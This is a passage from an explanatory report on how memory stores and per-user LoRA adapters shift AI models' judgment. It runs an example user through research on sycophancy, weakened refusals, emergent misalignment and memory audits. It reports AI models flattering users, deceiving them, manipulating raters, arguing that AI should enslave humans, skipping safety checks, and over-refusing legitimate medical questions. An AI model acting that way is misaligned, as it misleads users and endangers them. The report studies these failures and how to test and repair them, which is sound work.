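They also claim that abstract memories do less harm than detailed ones, because Mem0, which stores short abstract facts, had the smallest increase. Their table supports this only in part. Mem0 has the lowest rate on four of the five models, but A-Mem, one of the frameworks they describe as detailed, has the lowest rate on GPT-4o. The frameworks also differ in how they search and what they store, so even a consistent ranking wouldn't show that abstraction is the cause.

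### Personal details in unrelated tasks

*OP-Bench* gives another reason to doubt that claim. Its 1,700 items test whether an assistant brings up irrelevant personal details, is sycophantic, or repeats the same facts about a user in answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for resisting false factual claims, for example, fell from 88.6 out of 100 to between 55.8 and 62.0.

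Here the systems that summarize did worse than plain retrieval of past records. GPT-4o-mini's overall score fell by 32.7 percent with plain retrieval and by 44.3 to 51.3 percent with Mem0, MemOS and MemU. Most of the difference came from questions unrelated to the user. On false factual claims, however, GPT-4o-mini did better with Mem0 (44.4) than with plain retrieval (38.6). Mem0 does comparatively well at refusing harmful requests but badly at resisting a user's moral misconceptions, and no memory design is safest on every test.

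The repetition items make up about half of *OP-Bench* and may exaggerate the problem a little, because the score falls whenever answers to different questions resemble each other, even when the user wants them to. Ana, for example, wants all her dinner ideas to be vegetarian.

The researchers suggest two causes. The memory systems usually returned something even when no record was relevant. The models also gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length, although attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer.

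The same spillover can change what an agent does. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories of everyday traits, such as impatience, affect the settings an agent chooses for unrelated professional tools. Failures rose from 5.1 percent without memory to over 50 percent with it. Ana's assistant could make a similar mistake if it took her preference for short answers as a preference for shortcuts and skipped a safety check while working on her files.

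### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a gate, a filter that controls which retrieved memories enter the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose gating user profiles when a task calls for correction, but they didn't test it. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues tested a gate for individual memories. A language model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact, and classifies the question as objective or personal. A fixed table then determines whether to keep, drop or rewrite the memory. A rewritten belief begins with a warning such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact", which suits Ana's belief about the supplement.

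Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44.0 percent accuracy across five kinds of task with the gate, but only 13.5 percent with all memories removed, because some of the tasks require memory. The gate also reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four of the small, open models tested. It helped much less when a user's preference conflicted with evidence, such as when their favorite laptop had worse specifications than another. In those cases, the models still sided with the user at least 70 percent of the time. Rewriting every memory worked about as well as the gate on some models. The gate requires an extra model call for each new question and its set of memories.

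Zhang and colleagues' MemGate avoids that call. It is a small trained network, with 9 million parameters, that sits between the memory search and the prompt and weakens the parts of a memory that don't suit the request. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the leakage of personal details into unrelated areas from 27.0 to 3.5 percent, while a score for recalling facts rose from 38.9 to 40.8. Such averages can hide a rare but serious mistake. A gate that nearly always works well could still leave out Ana's allergy when she asks about a tooth infection.

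Leaving out a user's profile may hurt an assistant's answers less than one would expect. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compares answers written with and without the profile. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user preferred the answer written without it 62.5 percent of the time, and those who saw the user's true profile still did so 54.8 percent of the time. Profiles helped most when the right answer depended on the user and the conversation didn't yet include enough information about them.

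A provider could also move the profile further from the question. In the SycoDrift tests, putting 32,000 tokens of technical text between the two reduced the rise in inappropriate agreement from 6.97 to 2.42 points. Adding that much filler to each request would be expensive, and it would probably also weaken the profile's useful effects. *Towards Natural Personalization* found that models follow a preference less well when more text comes after it, so Ana might get a franker answer about her supplement but also a chicken recipe that ignores her food preferences.

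Other remedies change how the system writes memories or add a check before the model answers. Bensal and colleagues tried three on Mem0: a caution that memories may be opinions or misconceptions, extraction that includes the assistant's replies, and prose summaries in place of short facts. Guo and colleagues tested an intent check, in which the agent looks for memories that might make the request seem justified before it answers, and adds a reminder not to use personal information to excuse anything unsafe. The table gives failure rates and recall scores before and after each remedy. The recall scores come from versions of the LoCoMo test that were scored differently, so they can be compared only within a row.

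| Remedy | Failure tested | Failure rate | Recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution in the prompt | Moral sycophancy | 41.0% → 26.5% | 73.6 → 72.6 |
| Including the assistant's replies | Moral sycophancy | 41.0% → 20.3% | 73.6 → 75.2 |
| Prose summaries | Moral sycophancy | 41.0% → 12.8% | 73.6 → 75.7 |
| Intent check with MemOS | Harmful answers | 28.7% → 19.6% | 44.2 → 44.9 |
| Intent check with MemU | Harmful answers | 28.5% → 19.4% | 34.7 → 34.1 |
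| Intent check with A-Mem | Harmful answers | 29.7% → 24.1% | 30.0 → 24.4 |

Prose summaries look best here, but Bensal and colleagues had no way to update them and expect them to get worse as histories grow and new statements contradict old ones. A drawback of including the assistant's replies is that the extraction step often attributed the assistant's corrections to the user. Ana's record might then list as her opinions both that the supplement replaces her tablets and that it doesn't.

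The intent check barely reduced recall with MemOS and MemU but cut it by nearly a fifth with A-Mem. Guo and colleagues tested it only on GPT-4o-mini, which gave harmful answers 23.1 percent of the time without memory. With MemOS and MemU, the check brought the rate below that, so it probably makes the model more cautious in general as well as canceling the effect of the memories. An assistant with such a check might also refuse some of Ana's legitimate questions about her medicines.

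The trade-off was harder to avoid in *OP-Bench*, which tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories after retrieval. Three of them, including a reminder to check whether a memory is relevant, improved scores by up to 20 percent but reduced recall by up to 8.5 percent. The other two left recall about the same and improved scores by at most 6.7 percent. With every method, the models still scored much lower than they did without memory.

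## How per-user training changes an assistant's judgment

A profile of Ana is text in the prompt, and the model can weigh it against everything else there. Her LoRA adapter instead adds a term, (α/r) B A h, to a layer's output for every input h. The term is zero only when BA maps h to zero. Training doesn't push this term toward zero on text unrelated to Ana, because the objective only rewards making her own examples more probable. An adapter that learned from her chats to give short answers therefore also affects the model's output, strongly or weakly, when she asks about a drug interaction or wants a student's essay graded.

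### What a personal adapter does to unrelated text

In *User as Engram*, Li (2026), who works at the company Pine AI, measured this spillover and calls it contamination. Li gave 20 synthetic users 34 facts each, such as the name of a cardiologist, and trained a rank-64 LoRA for each user on a model with 1.22 billion parameters. Li then tested each adapted model on general text unrelated to the user, measuring bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

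The untouched model's loss was 0.73 bits per byte. The personal adapters raised it by 1.784 on average, more than tripling it, and the increase ranged from 0.44 to 3.74 across the 20 users. When Li stored the same facts as rows in a memory table instead, the loss rose by only 0.00005.

The size of the damage depends partly on how a developer trains the adapter. Rank 64 is high for 34 facts, and in another of Li's tests a rank-64 adapter contaminated unrelated text 2.7 times as much as a rank-16 one. A higher loss may mean only that the model has become worse at predicting text, so it doesn't show that the model's standards have changed. Park and colleagues' per-user LoRAs, for example, lowered scores on a test of general knowledge.

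### Storing a fact at an address

Li's alternative needs a model with an extra part called an Engram, a design from researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In Li's models, two of the layers can look things up in a large table. At each position in the text, the model puts the last two tokens and the last three tokens through fixed hash functions, which turn them into row numbers. It fetches those rows as a vector e and adds them to its running state h:

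h ← h + g W_V e

The matrix W_V converts the rows into the form the rest of the model uses. The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the rows fit the current state.

To store Ana's allergy, the system could start from a trigger phrase such as "I am allergic to". The last tokens of the phrase select about 16 rows, and the system adjusts only those rows, by gradient descent, until the model continues the phrase with "penicillin". In Li's tests with 16 facts, this raised the gate at the trigger from 0.02 to 0.99 and changed nothing at any other position. The server swaps in Ana's rows when she sends a request and restores the originals afterwards.

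The drawback of this precision is that the lookup depends on exact words. Li stored a user's favorite spice under "My favorite spice is", but when the prompt was "I love the spice", the model ranked the right word about 1,400th. Storing the fact under every expected phrasing solves that problem, but it wouldn't help when Ana asks how to take amoxicillin. Her question contains none of the words in the stored fact, so the model would have to connect the two itself.

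Li tested whether a model could combine pairs of facts, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex". The model recalled single facts 99.2 percent of the time, but correctly answered questions that required combining two facts 12.9 percent of the time, and some of those correct answers were coincidences.

### Recalling facts without reasoning from them

Personal LoRAs had the same weakness. They recalled 99 percent of the facts when asked directly but answered only 6 percent of indirect questions, such as where a user should go for a heart check-up while visiting her daughter. For 17 of the 20 users, the adapted model did worse on indirect questions than the original model. According to Li, this happens because an adapter trained on a handful of examples learns to link a question to its answer, and the rest of the model can't readily combine that link with anything else.

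Li therefore stored each user's facts in memory rows and trained a single shared adapter on ten other users to reason from personal facts. This combination answered 44 percent of indirect questions, and no user got worse results than with the untouched model. The shared adapter contaminated unrelated text by 0.386 bits per byte, but the personal rows added almost nothing to that.

The harm to reasoning mostly disappeared on models that had already learned to follow instructions, as commercial assistants have. Li trained personal LoRAs on four such models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on indirect questions rose by 9 to 22 points on average, and it fell for at most 20 percent of users. Li believes that the contamination remains and that a stronger model's own reasoning hides it.

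Li also reports that memory rows with the shared adapter overtake retrieval at about 100 facts, but the comparison was uneven. The memory table held only the user's own 34 facts throughout, while Li padded the retrieval pool with other users' facts. A provider would normally search only Ana's records when answering Ana. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, retrieval answered about 55 percent of indirect questions when it searched only the user's 34 facts. It fell below the memory rows' 44 percent when the pool reached 100 facts, and was 14 points behind at 1,000. Retrieval combined with the shared adapter stayed ahead of the memory rows at every pool size, though its lead shrank from 10 points to 3. In a separate test that put more facts into one user's table, direct recall fell from 68 percent at 100 facts to 35 percent at 1,000.

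Li's models are tiny by current standards, and Li had to train them from scratch because nobody had released a model with an Engram. The experiments also concern facts rather than values. They show that a personal adapter disrupts the model's handling of unrelated text, but not whether training on Ana's diet would change how the assistant judges her behavior at her father's birthday dinner.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

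Safety research comes closer to measuring judgment, since it tests whether a fine-tuned model still refuses requests it should refuse. According to *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behavior. They also reported that some parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA, may weaken it more than full fine-tuning does.

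Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how this happens. They trained a copy of a model on unsafe answers and subtracted the original weights, which gave them a "danger direction". They made a "safety direction" in the same way, from a copy trained to prefer safe answers. Then they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples and measured how far its weights had moved along each direction:

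p(t) = ⟨θ_t − θ₀, V⟩ / ‖V‖

Here θ₀ is the set of starting weights, θ_t is the weights after t steps, and V is one of the two directions. In Qwen3-8B, movement along the danger direction grew steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 at first, but later dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. A provider that tested Ana's adapter early in training might find nothing wrong with it.

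Wang and colleagues also scored each example by how much more one training step on it moved the weights toward danger than toward safety. They ranked the examples by score and fine-tuned a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000. Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 71 percent of harmful questions after training on the riskiest group and to 3 percent after training on the least risky. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 80 and 5 percent.

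So two users with equally innocent histories could end up with adapters that differ greatly in safety. However, some of the risky examples may be less innocent than they look. An existing safety-rating model for text also picked out a dangerous group of examples, and Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers 60 percent of the time after training on it. The researchers also chose a learning rate that would increase the damage. They made ten passes over the data, which is not extreme for personal adapters, since Salemi and Zamani made 50 passes over each user's records.

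Other results are much milder. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should train a model until it does its new task well, as a practitioner would, before judging its safety. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA, mostly on tasks with checkable answers such as school math, and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions after each pass through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes, then less common. By the last pass, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, the 4-billion-parameter model was safer, and the 1-billion-parameter model was less safe on average.

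They also found a flaw in the usual way of measuring harm. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered an unsafe request with a single letter, and the automated judge often labeled that meaningless reply unsafe, even though it showed a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. An adapter trained on Ana's preference for short answers could cause the same error if it cut replies down to fragments.

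The two studies used different training data and different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals but often doesn't, and that a provider would have to test each adapter to find out.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly on unrelated matters, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. In response to requests unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans.

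*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* mentions a survey in which experts failed to predict this result. The paper found that a model can learn to do harm only within the narrow task, but that training tends to make it harmful in general because that solution is more stable and more efficient.

Training data can cause misalignment even when it looks harmless, which matters for personalization. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained models on unpopular but harmless tastes and found misalignment in several of the models. Further tests suggested that the unpopularity of the tastes was the cause. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes another experiment in which Evans's team trained a model on 90 innocuous facts about a person, such as a favorite soup or composer. The model inferred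 that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him.

Ana's messages don't point to one notorious man, as the facts in that experiment did, but a model trained on them might still infer a type of person, such as someone who distrusts doctors, and adopt other opinions it associates with that type. A memory that lists her tastes could also lead a model to stereotype her, but she could at least read the list.

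Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark, EMERGE, that separates the forms this can take. Earlier studies mostly reported one overall rate of bad answers, often based on fewer than about fifty questions. EMERGE has 3,202 items and scores eight behaviors separately:

- abusive content
- hostility to humans
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
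- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination
- sycophancy

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and compared each model's answers before and after. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. Suppose an adapter learned from Ana's chats that her supplement replaces her tablets. Repeating that claim would be wrong and dangerous, but it would not count as emergent misalignment, whereas starting to deceive her about her taxes would. The researchers also measured general ability to distinguish bad conduct from incompetence.

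Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed in which behaviors had worsened. A provider that tested Ana's adapter only for dangerous content could therefore miss a rise in sycophancy, which is more likely to affect her.

EMERGE also offers some reassurance. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment. The misalignment therefore seems to require bad or odd content, not just fine-tuning. Ana's mistaken belief would presumably make up a few lines among thousands, whereas the datasets that caused misalignment consist mostly of bad or odd content. But using a small adapter would not protect her, because earlier studies produced the effect even with a single rank-1 adapter.

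### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, changed its judgment after OpenAI trained it on what users liked. OpenAI rolled out the updated model on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

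A made-up example shows how a small shift in weighting can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer to Ana's supplement question 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20 percent, the honest answer comes out ahead, 0.8 to 0.6. At 30 percent, the flattering answer comes out ahead, 0.9 to 0.7, and training pushes the model toward it.

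OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Automated tests of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat such problems as a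 reason to block a launch.

That update went to all users at once, so many people could notice the change and complain. If a provider trained an adapter on Ana's approval alone, she would be the only one to see its answers, and she would probably like them. Training on approval can also teach a model to manipulate the particular users who reward it.

### Training on one person's ratings

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, come closest to testing what happens when developers train on one person's approval. They started with a reward model that was good at recognizing safe and well-reasoned answers, and fine-tuned separate copies on individual users' choices. Copies trained on synthetic users' choices predicted those users' preferences much better, but their scores on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 percent. Those scores stayed largely stable in copies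 trained on the choices of five real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts.

The real annotators may have avoided the loss because their preferences were already close to the majority's, which matched each annotator's choices 81 to 87 percent of the time. One synthetic user agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time, and a shared reward model worked badly for that user while a personal one worked well. If this pattern holds for real people, those with the most unusual preferences would gain the most from personal training and also face the greatest risk from it.

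*One Adapts to Any* similarly warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may exaggerate that user's preferences. It suggests regularization across users, which would keep one person's reward model from straying too far from other people's, or training constraints that encourage diverse preferences. For preferences that conflict with shared safety limits, one of its suggestions is to combine the personal score with a shared safety model that filters unsafe answers. Ana's ratings could then still push her assistant toward short replies, but the filter should block an answer that tells her to stop taking her tablets.

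Dong and colleagues trained reward models, which affect an assistant only when a provider uses them to choose its answers or train it. Very little of the evidence on contamination, refusals or emergent misalignment comes from adapters trained on one real person's data. Li's users were synthetic, and the safety studies fine-tuned models on task datasets that no single user wrote. These studies show that a small change in weights can have broad effects, but it is still unknown how often an adapter trained on a real person's chats would have them.

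### Repairing an adapter after training

A provider could correct Ana's adapter before using it. Several methods do this by comparing two versions of the shared model, one from before alignment training and one from after. The difference between their weights,

V = W_aligned − W_base

shows what alignment training changed in each layer. Its main directions form what researchers call a safe subspace, and they assume that an update within that subspace is less likely to damage safety.

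SafeLoRA, an earlier method, projects an adapter's update onto this subspace, so that whatever lies outside is lost. It does so only in layers where the projected update differs from the original by more than a set threshold. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, propose a gentler version. They find the main directions of V on the input and output sides of each weight matrix and build two projectors, P_R for inputs and P_L for outputs. With these they split the adapter's update ΔW = BA into four blocks:

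| Block | Inputs in the safe subspace | Outputs in the safe subspace |
|---|---|---|
| P_L ΔW P_R | Yes | Yes |
| P_L ΔW (I − P_R) | No | Yes |
| (I − P_L) ΔW P_R | Yes | No |
| (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R) | No | No |

CSULoRA keeps the top block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the block's energy, the sum of its squared entries. E_ref is the energy of the top block plus 5 percent of the energy of the whole update. A block with a tenth of the reference energy keeps 91 percent of its strength, one with equal energy keeps half, and one with three times as much keeps a quarter. Finally, the method compresses the result back into two thin matrices of the original rank, which loses a little more. None of this requires further training.

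To test the method, the researchers deliberately made two small models less safe by training LoRA adapters on 19,000 ordinary examples mixed with 1,000 unsafe ones. They included the unsafe examples because they had found that harmless data alone weakened safety only inconsistently. In the table, "skill" is the average score for following detailed instructions, which the training was meant to improve, and "harmful" is the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

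| Version | Llama 3.2 3B: skill | Llama: harmful | Gemma 3 4B: skill | Gemma: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both models. It removed 3.8 of the 9.4 points of skill that fine-tuning had added to Llama, but didn't reduce Gemma's skill. SafeLoRA worked on Gemma but not on Llama, at least with its default threshold.

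The test counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model also became less sycophantic or less likely to deceive. The safe subspace is also only a proxy for safety, because alignment training teaches style and instruction following as well. The method would presumably weaken the parts of a personal adapter that least resemble ordinary alignment training. Those might include the supplement error, but also the unusual preferences that were the reason for training Ana's adapter.

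A provider would also have to repeat the repair whenever Ana's adapter learned from new conversations. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this work. They train one safety adapter for a whole family of models, add it to each fine-tuned model, and use a few examples to adjust only its strength in each layer. In their tests on five models, fine-tuning on ordinary classification and reading tasks raised the rate of harmful answers by 7.7 percentage points on average. Adding the safety adapter then lowered it by 11.5 points and left accuracy on the tasks almost unchanged.

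## Inspecting what an assistant has learned about a user

Before anyone can correct a memory or repair an adapter, they have to find out what is wrong with it. Suppose Ana opens her settings and reads "Ana manages her blood pressure with a supplement". She now knows that the system has stored this sentence, but not where it came from. It could have come from something she wrote, a receipt in her email or a guess by the model. She also can't tell how it affects the answers she gets.

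### What the user sees and what the system can use

A memory page may not show everything the system has stored about a user. ChatGPT's summary page shows only highlights, and OpenAI says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources the page doesn't display individually. Ana might find no mention of her supplement there and still get answers that take it into account.

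Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says the Topics page lists everything Claude remembers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) includes "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the data Google collects. Eligible users can review and change a memory summary, but it may not contain every insight.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) tested how much of what an assistant remembers about its users they can see. In June and July 2026, the researchers opened free accounts with five assistants for two invented people, each with 83 personal details, such as their blood type. The details had unusual values, so an assistant was unlikely to guess them. The researchers mentioned the details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember anything. Then they deleted the chats, left the memory in place, and looked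 for each detail in three ways: on the memory page, by asking "What do you remember about me?", and by asking about that detail. The table shows the share of the 83 details that each method found.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |

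On average, specific questions recovered 21 percentage points more than the memory page showed. Some of the extra details may have come from leftover copies of the deleted chats. Either way, the assistants could use information that the page didn't show. Claude did best, and its percentages were equal, but its page still left out 5 of the 26 details that the three methods together found in its memory. Anthropic has since moved its users to a new system. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes this system as a list of short files that users can read and edit.

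Asking the assistant isn't reliable either. ChatGPT gave 71 percent of the details in at least one answer to a specific question, but only 35 percent of its answers to such questions contained the detail. Copilot denied having one user's birth date when Jarin and colleagues asked directly, then revealed it in response to a more manipulative prompt.

Providers also give some indication of which memories an answer used. ChatGPT can list sources under a response, but OpenAI warns that they "may not show every factor" behind it. Claude links to past chats that it refers to. Gemini usually adds the label "Your saved info" when it has used saved information, although Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label sometimes appears by mistake. Users can also ask Gemini whether it used past chats, as 9to5Google (2026) reports, but the model generates that reply like any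 other and may get it wrong. Even an accurate list of sources shows only what the model had in its context, so it could include a chat that made no difference to the answer.

### Where memories come from

Two studies have examined the memories ChatGPT stored about users who donated their data for research. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed 2,050 entries from 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe. Only 84, or 4 percent, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember", "store" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96 percent without a detectable request. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in several languages, allowing for typos, and also found that ChatGPT had created more than 95 percent of the entries without being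 asked.

A keyword search probably misses some requests to remember something, such as "From now on, keep it short", which may contain none of the phrases on the list. The result is still surprising, because OpenAI says the saved memories of that period relied on strong cues, but evidently those cues didn't have to be requests. Both studies used data from before ChatGPT switched to writing its memories in the background. With the new system, an examiner may find no single message that triggered a memory.

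An entry that nobody requested may still be accurate. Ana never asked ChatGPT to store that she is vegetarian, but she did say so. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how well each entry followed from the user's history:

| Support for the entry | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| The user stated it, or it paraphrases what they said | 77% |
| It follows logically from what they said | 14% |
| Weak support | 5% |
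| No support | 4% |

When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", an entry the judge considered weakly supported. Some entries with no apparent support came from uploaded files the judge couldn't see.

These figures may be a little too favorable, because the history the judge read included earlier memories as well as the user's messages. A wrong guess could count as support for a later entry that repeats it. The researchers also say that 84 percent of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, but this number is the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the history. The average is 47 percent when only the message that triggered the memory is counted. Shared words are also weak evidence that a memory reflects what the user said. If Ana asks "Can the supplement replace my tablets?" and the system stores "The supplement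 can replace her tablets", five of the six words match, although she only asked a question.

Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory similarly condensed temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. A dizzy spell that Ana mentioned once could become a lasting condition in her record.

A memory's origin can also get lost later. On Claude, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories made from it, so Ana could have an entry whose source no longer exists. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes an import tool that lets users paste in a summary of themselves written by another company's assistant. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, points out that software, not a person, assembled such a summary from asides in months of chats. If Ana imported one, Gemini would have the sentence about her supplement but not the conversation it came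 from.

### Asking with and without the profile

To find out what a profile does to an answer, an examiner can use the with-and-without comparison for value drift, also called a counterfactual test. For a question x and a profile c_u, the effect is

effect = P(good answer | c_u, x) − P(good answer | x)

Suppose Ana asks, "Can I skip my refill while I'm taking the supplement?" A good answer makes clear that the supplement can't replace her tablets. The grader should ignore length, because Ana asked for short answers.

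A model's wording is partly random, so comparing one answer generated with the user's profile to one generated without it proves little. Suppose the model gives a good answer 94 percent of the time without the profile and 76 percent of the time with it. That is a serious drop, but the two answers in a single pair would get the same grade about 73 percent of the time, and the test would seem to show no effect.

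With 50 answers of each kind, the examiner might count 47 good ones without the profile and 38 with it, a difference of 18 points. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/50 + 0.76 × 0.24/50) ≈ 0.135

or 13.5 points. The true effect is then probably between 4 and 32 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 10 answers of each kind, the margin would be about 30 points, and the same difference could easily be chance.

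The test also needs a third condition, in which the model gets a stranger's profile of about the same length. Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated text can make some models more agreeable. If the stranger's profile lowers the score as much as Ana's does, the cause is probably the extra text and not anything about Ana.

To find which memory is responsible, the examiner can remove one at a time and repeat the test. This fails when two memories cause the same harm. If the store contains both "Ana prefers natural remedies" and "Ana manages her blood pressure with a supplement", removing either one may change nothing because the other is enough. Testing every combination avoids this problem, but 20 memories have more than a million combinations. However, a memory system usually retrieves only a few items per question. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, the average was 1.3 for Mem0,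 about 2.5 for MemOS and between 4 and 8 for Zep. Three retrieved memories have only eight combinations, so collecting 50 answers for each would take 400 answers.

Ana can do a rough version of this herself. Gemini has a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates an answer. In ChatGPT, she can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized", although OpenAI says it may still use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. In Claude, she can pause memory. Each attempt gives her only one answer, so she would have to repeat it many times, preferably in new chats. The result would also apply only to that question and to the assistant's memory of her on that day.

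### Examining an adapter

An adapter has no page for Ana to read. The example adapter described earlier consists of 4.2 million numbers, and no particular number stands for penicillin or for short answers. The individual numbers don't even have a fixed meaning. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

(B R)(R⁻¹ A) = B A

so two adapters can contain completely different numbers and change the model in exactly the same way. Li's memory rows are easier to locate, since each fact has an address computed from a known phrase, but ordinary adapters have nothing similar.

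An examiner can still run the counterfactual test by switching off the adapter to get the shared model's answer. But the test reveals only problems that somebody thought to ask about.

Comparing activations can suggest where to look. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five token positions j, they subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other and averaged the result:

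δ_j = average of (h_after,j − h_before,j)

The difference, δ_j, often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. One technique translated δ_j into words. Another added a multiple of δ_j to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by promoting high-growth stocks.

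To test how useful the activation results were, an AI agent used them to try to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. With five questions per model, it identified the general aim of 91 percent of them. An agent without the activation results managed 39 percent, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with the activation results got a high grade for only 30 percent of the models.

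The method would probably work less well on Ana's adapter. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from an idea that all the training examples share, and mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data made the agents fail. Ana's chats cover recipes, emails and medicines. Her preference for short answers is present in all of them and might show up in the activations, but her belief about the supplement appears in only a few messages and probably would not.

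### Why clean training data is not enough

An examiner could instead read the adapter's training data. They would find "The capsules do the job now", and the provider could remove that sentence before training. But a model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it, an effect called subliminal learning.

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025, in an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). They told one model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers and separators, so a person reading the remaining lists would have found no reference to cats. They then fine-tuned a second model on those lists, and it often said cats when asked for its favorite animal.

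Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the adapter's rank, disappears when developers train all the weights, and doesn't occur in Llama 3.1, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. The effect still matters for personalization, because per-user fine-tuning usually uses LoRA.

Its fragility also makes it easy to miss. In one experiment, researchers passed on a preference for wolves to a model while it had its standard system prompt. With that prompt, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers, up from 8.9 percent before training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in only 12.9 percent. When training used a ChatGPT system prompt instead, the figure was 97.9 percent with that prompt and 0.9 percent with the standard one. A provider should therefore test Ana's adapter with the exact system prompt she will get, and test it again whenever that prompt changes.

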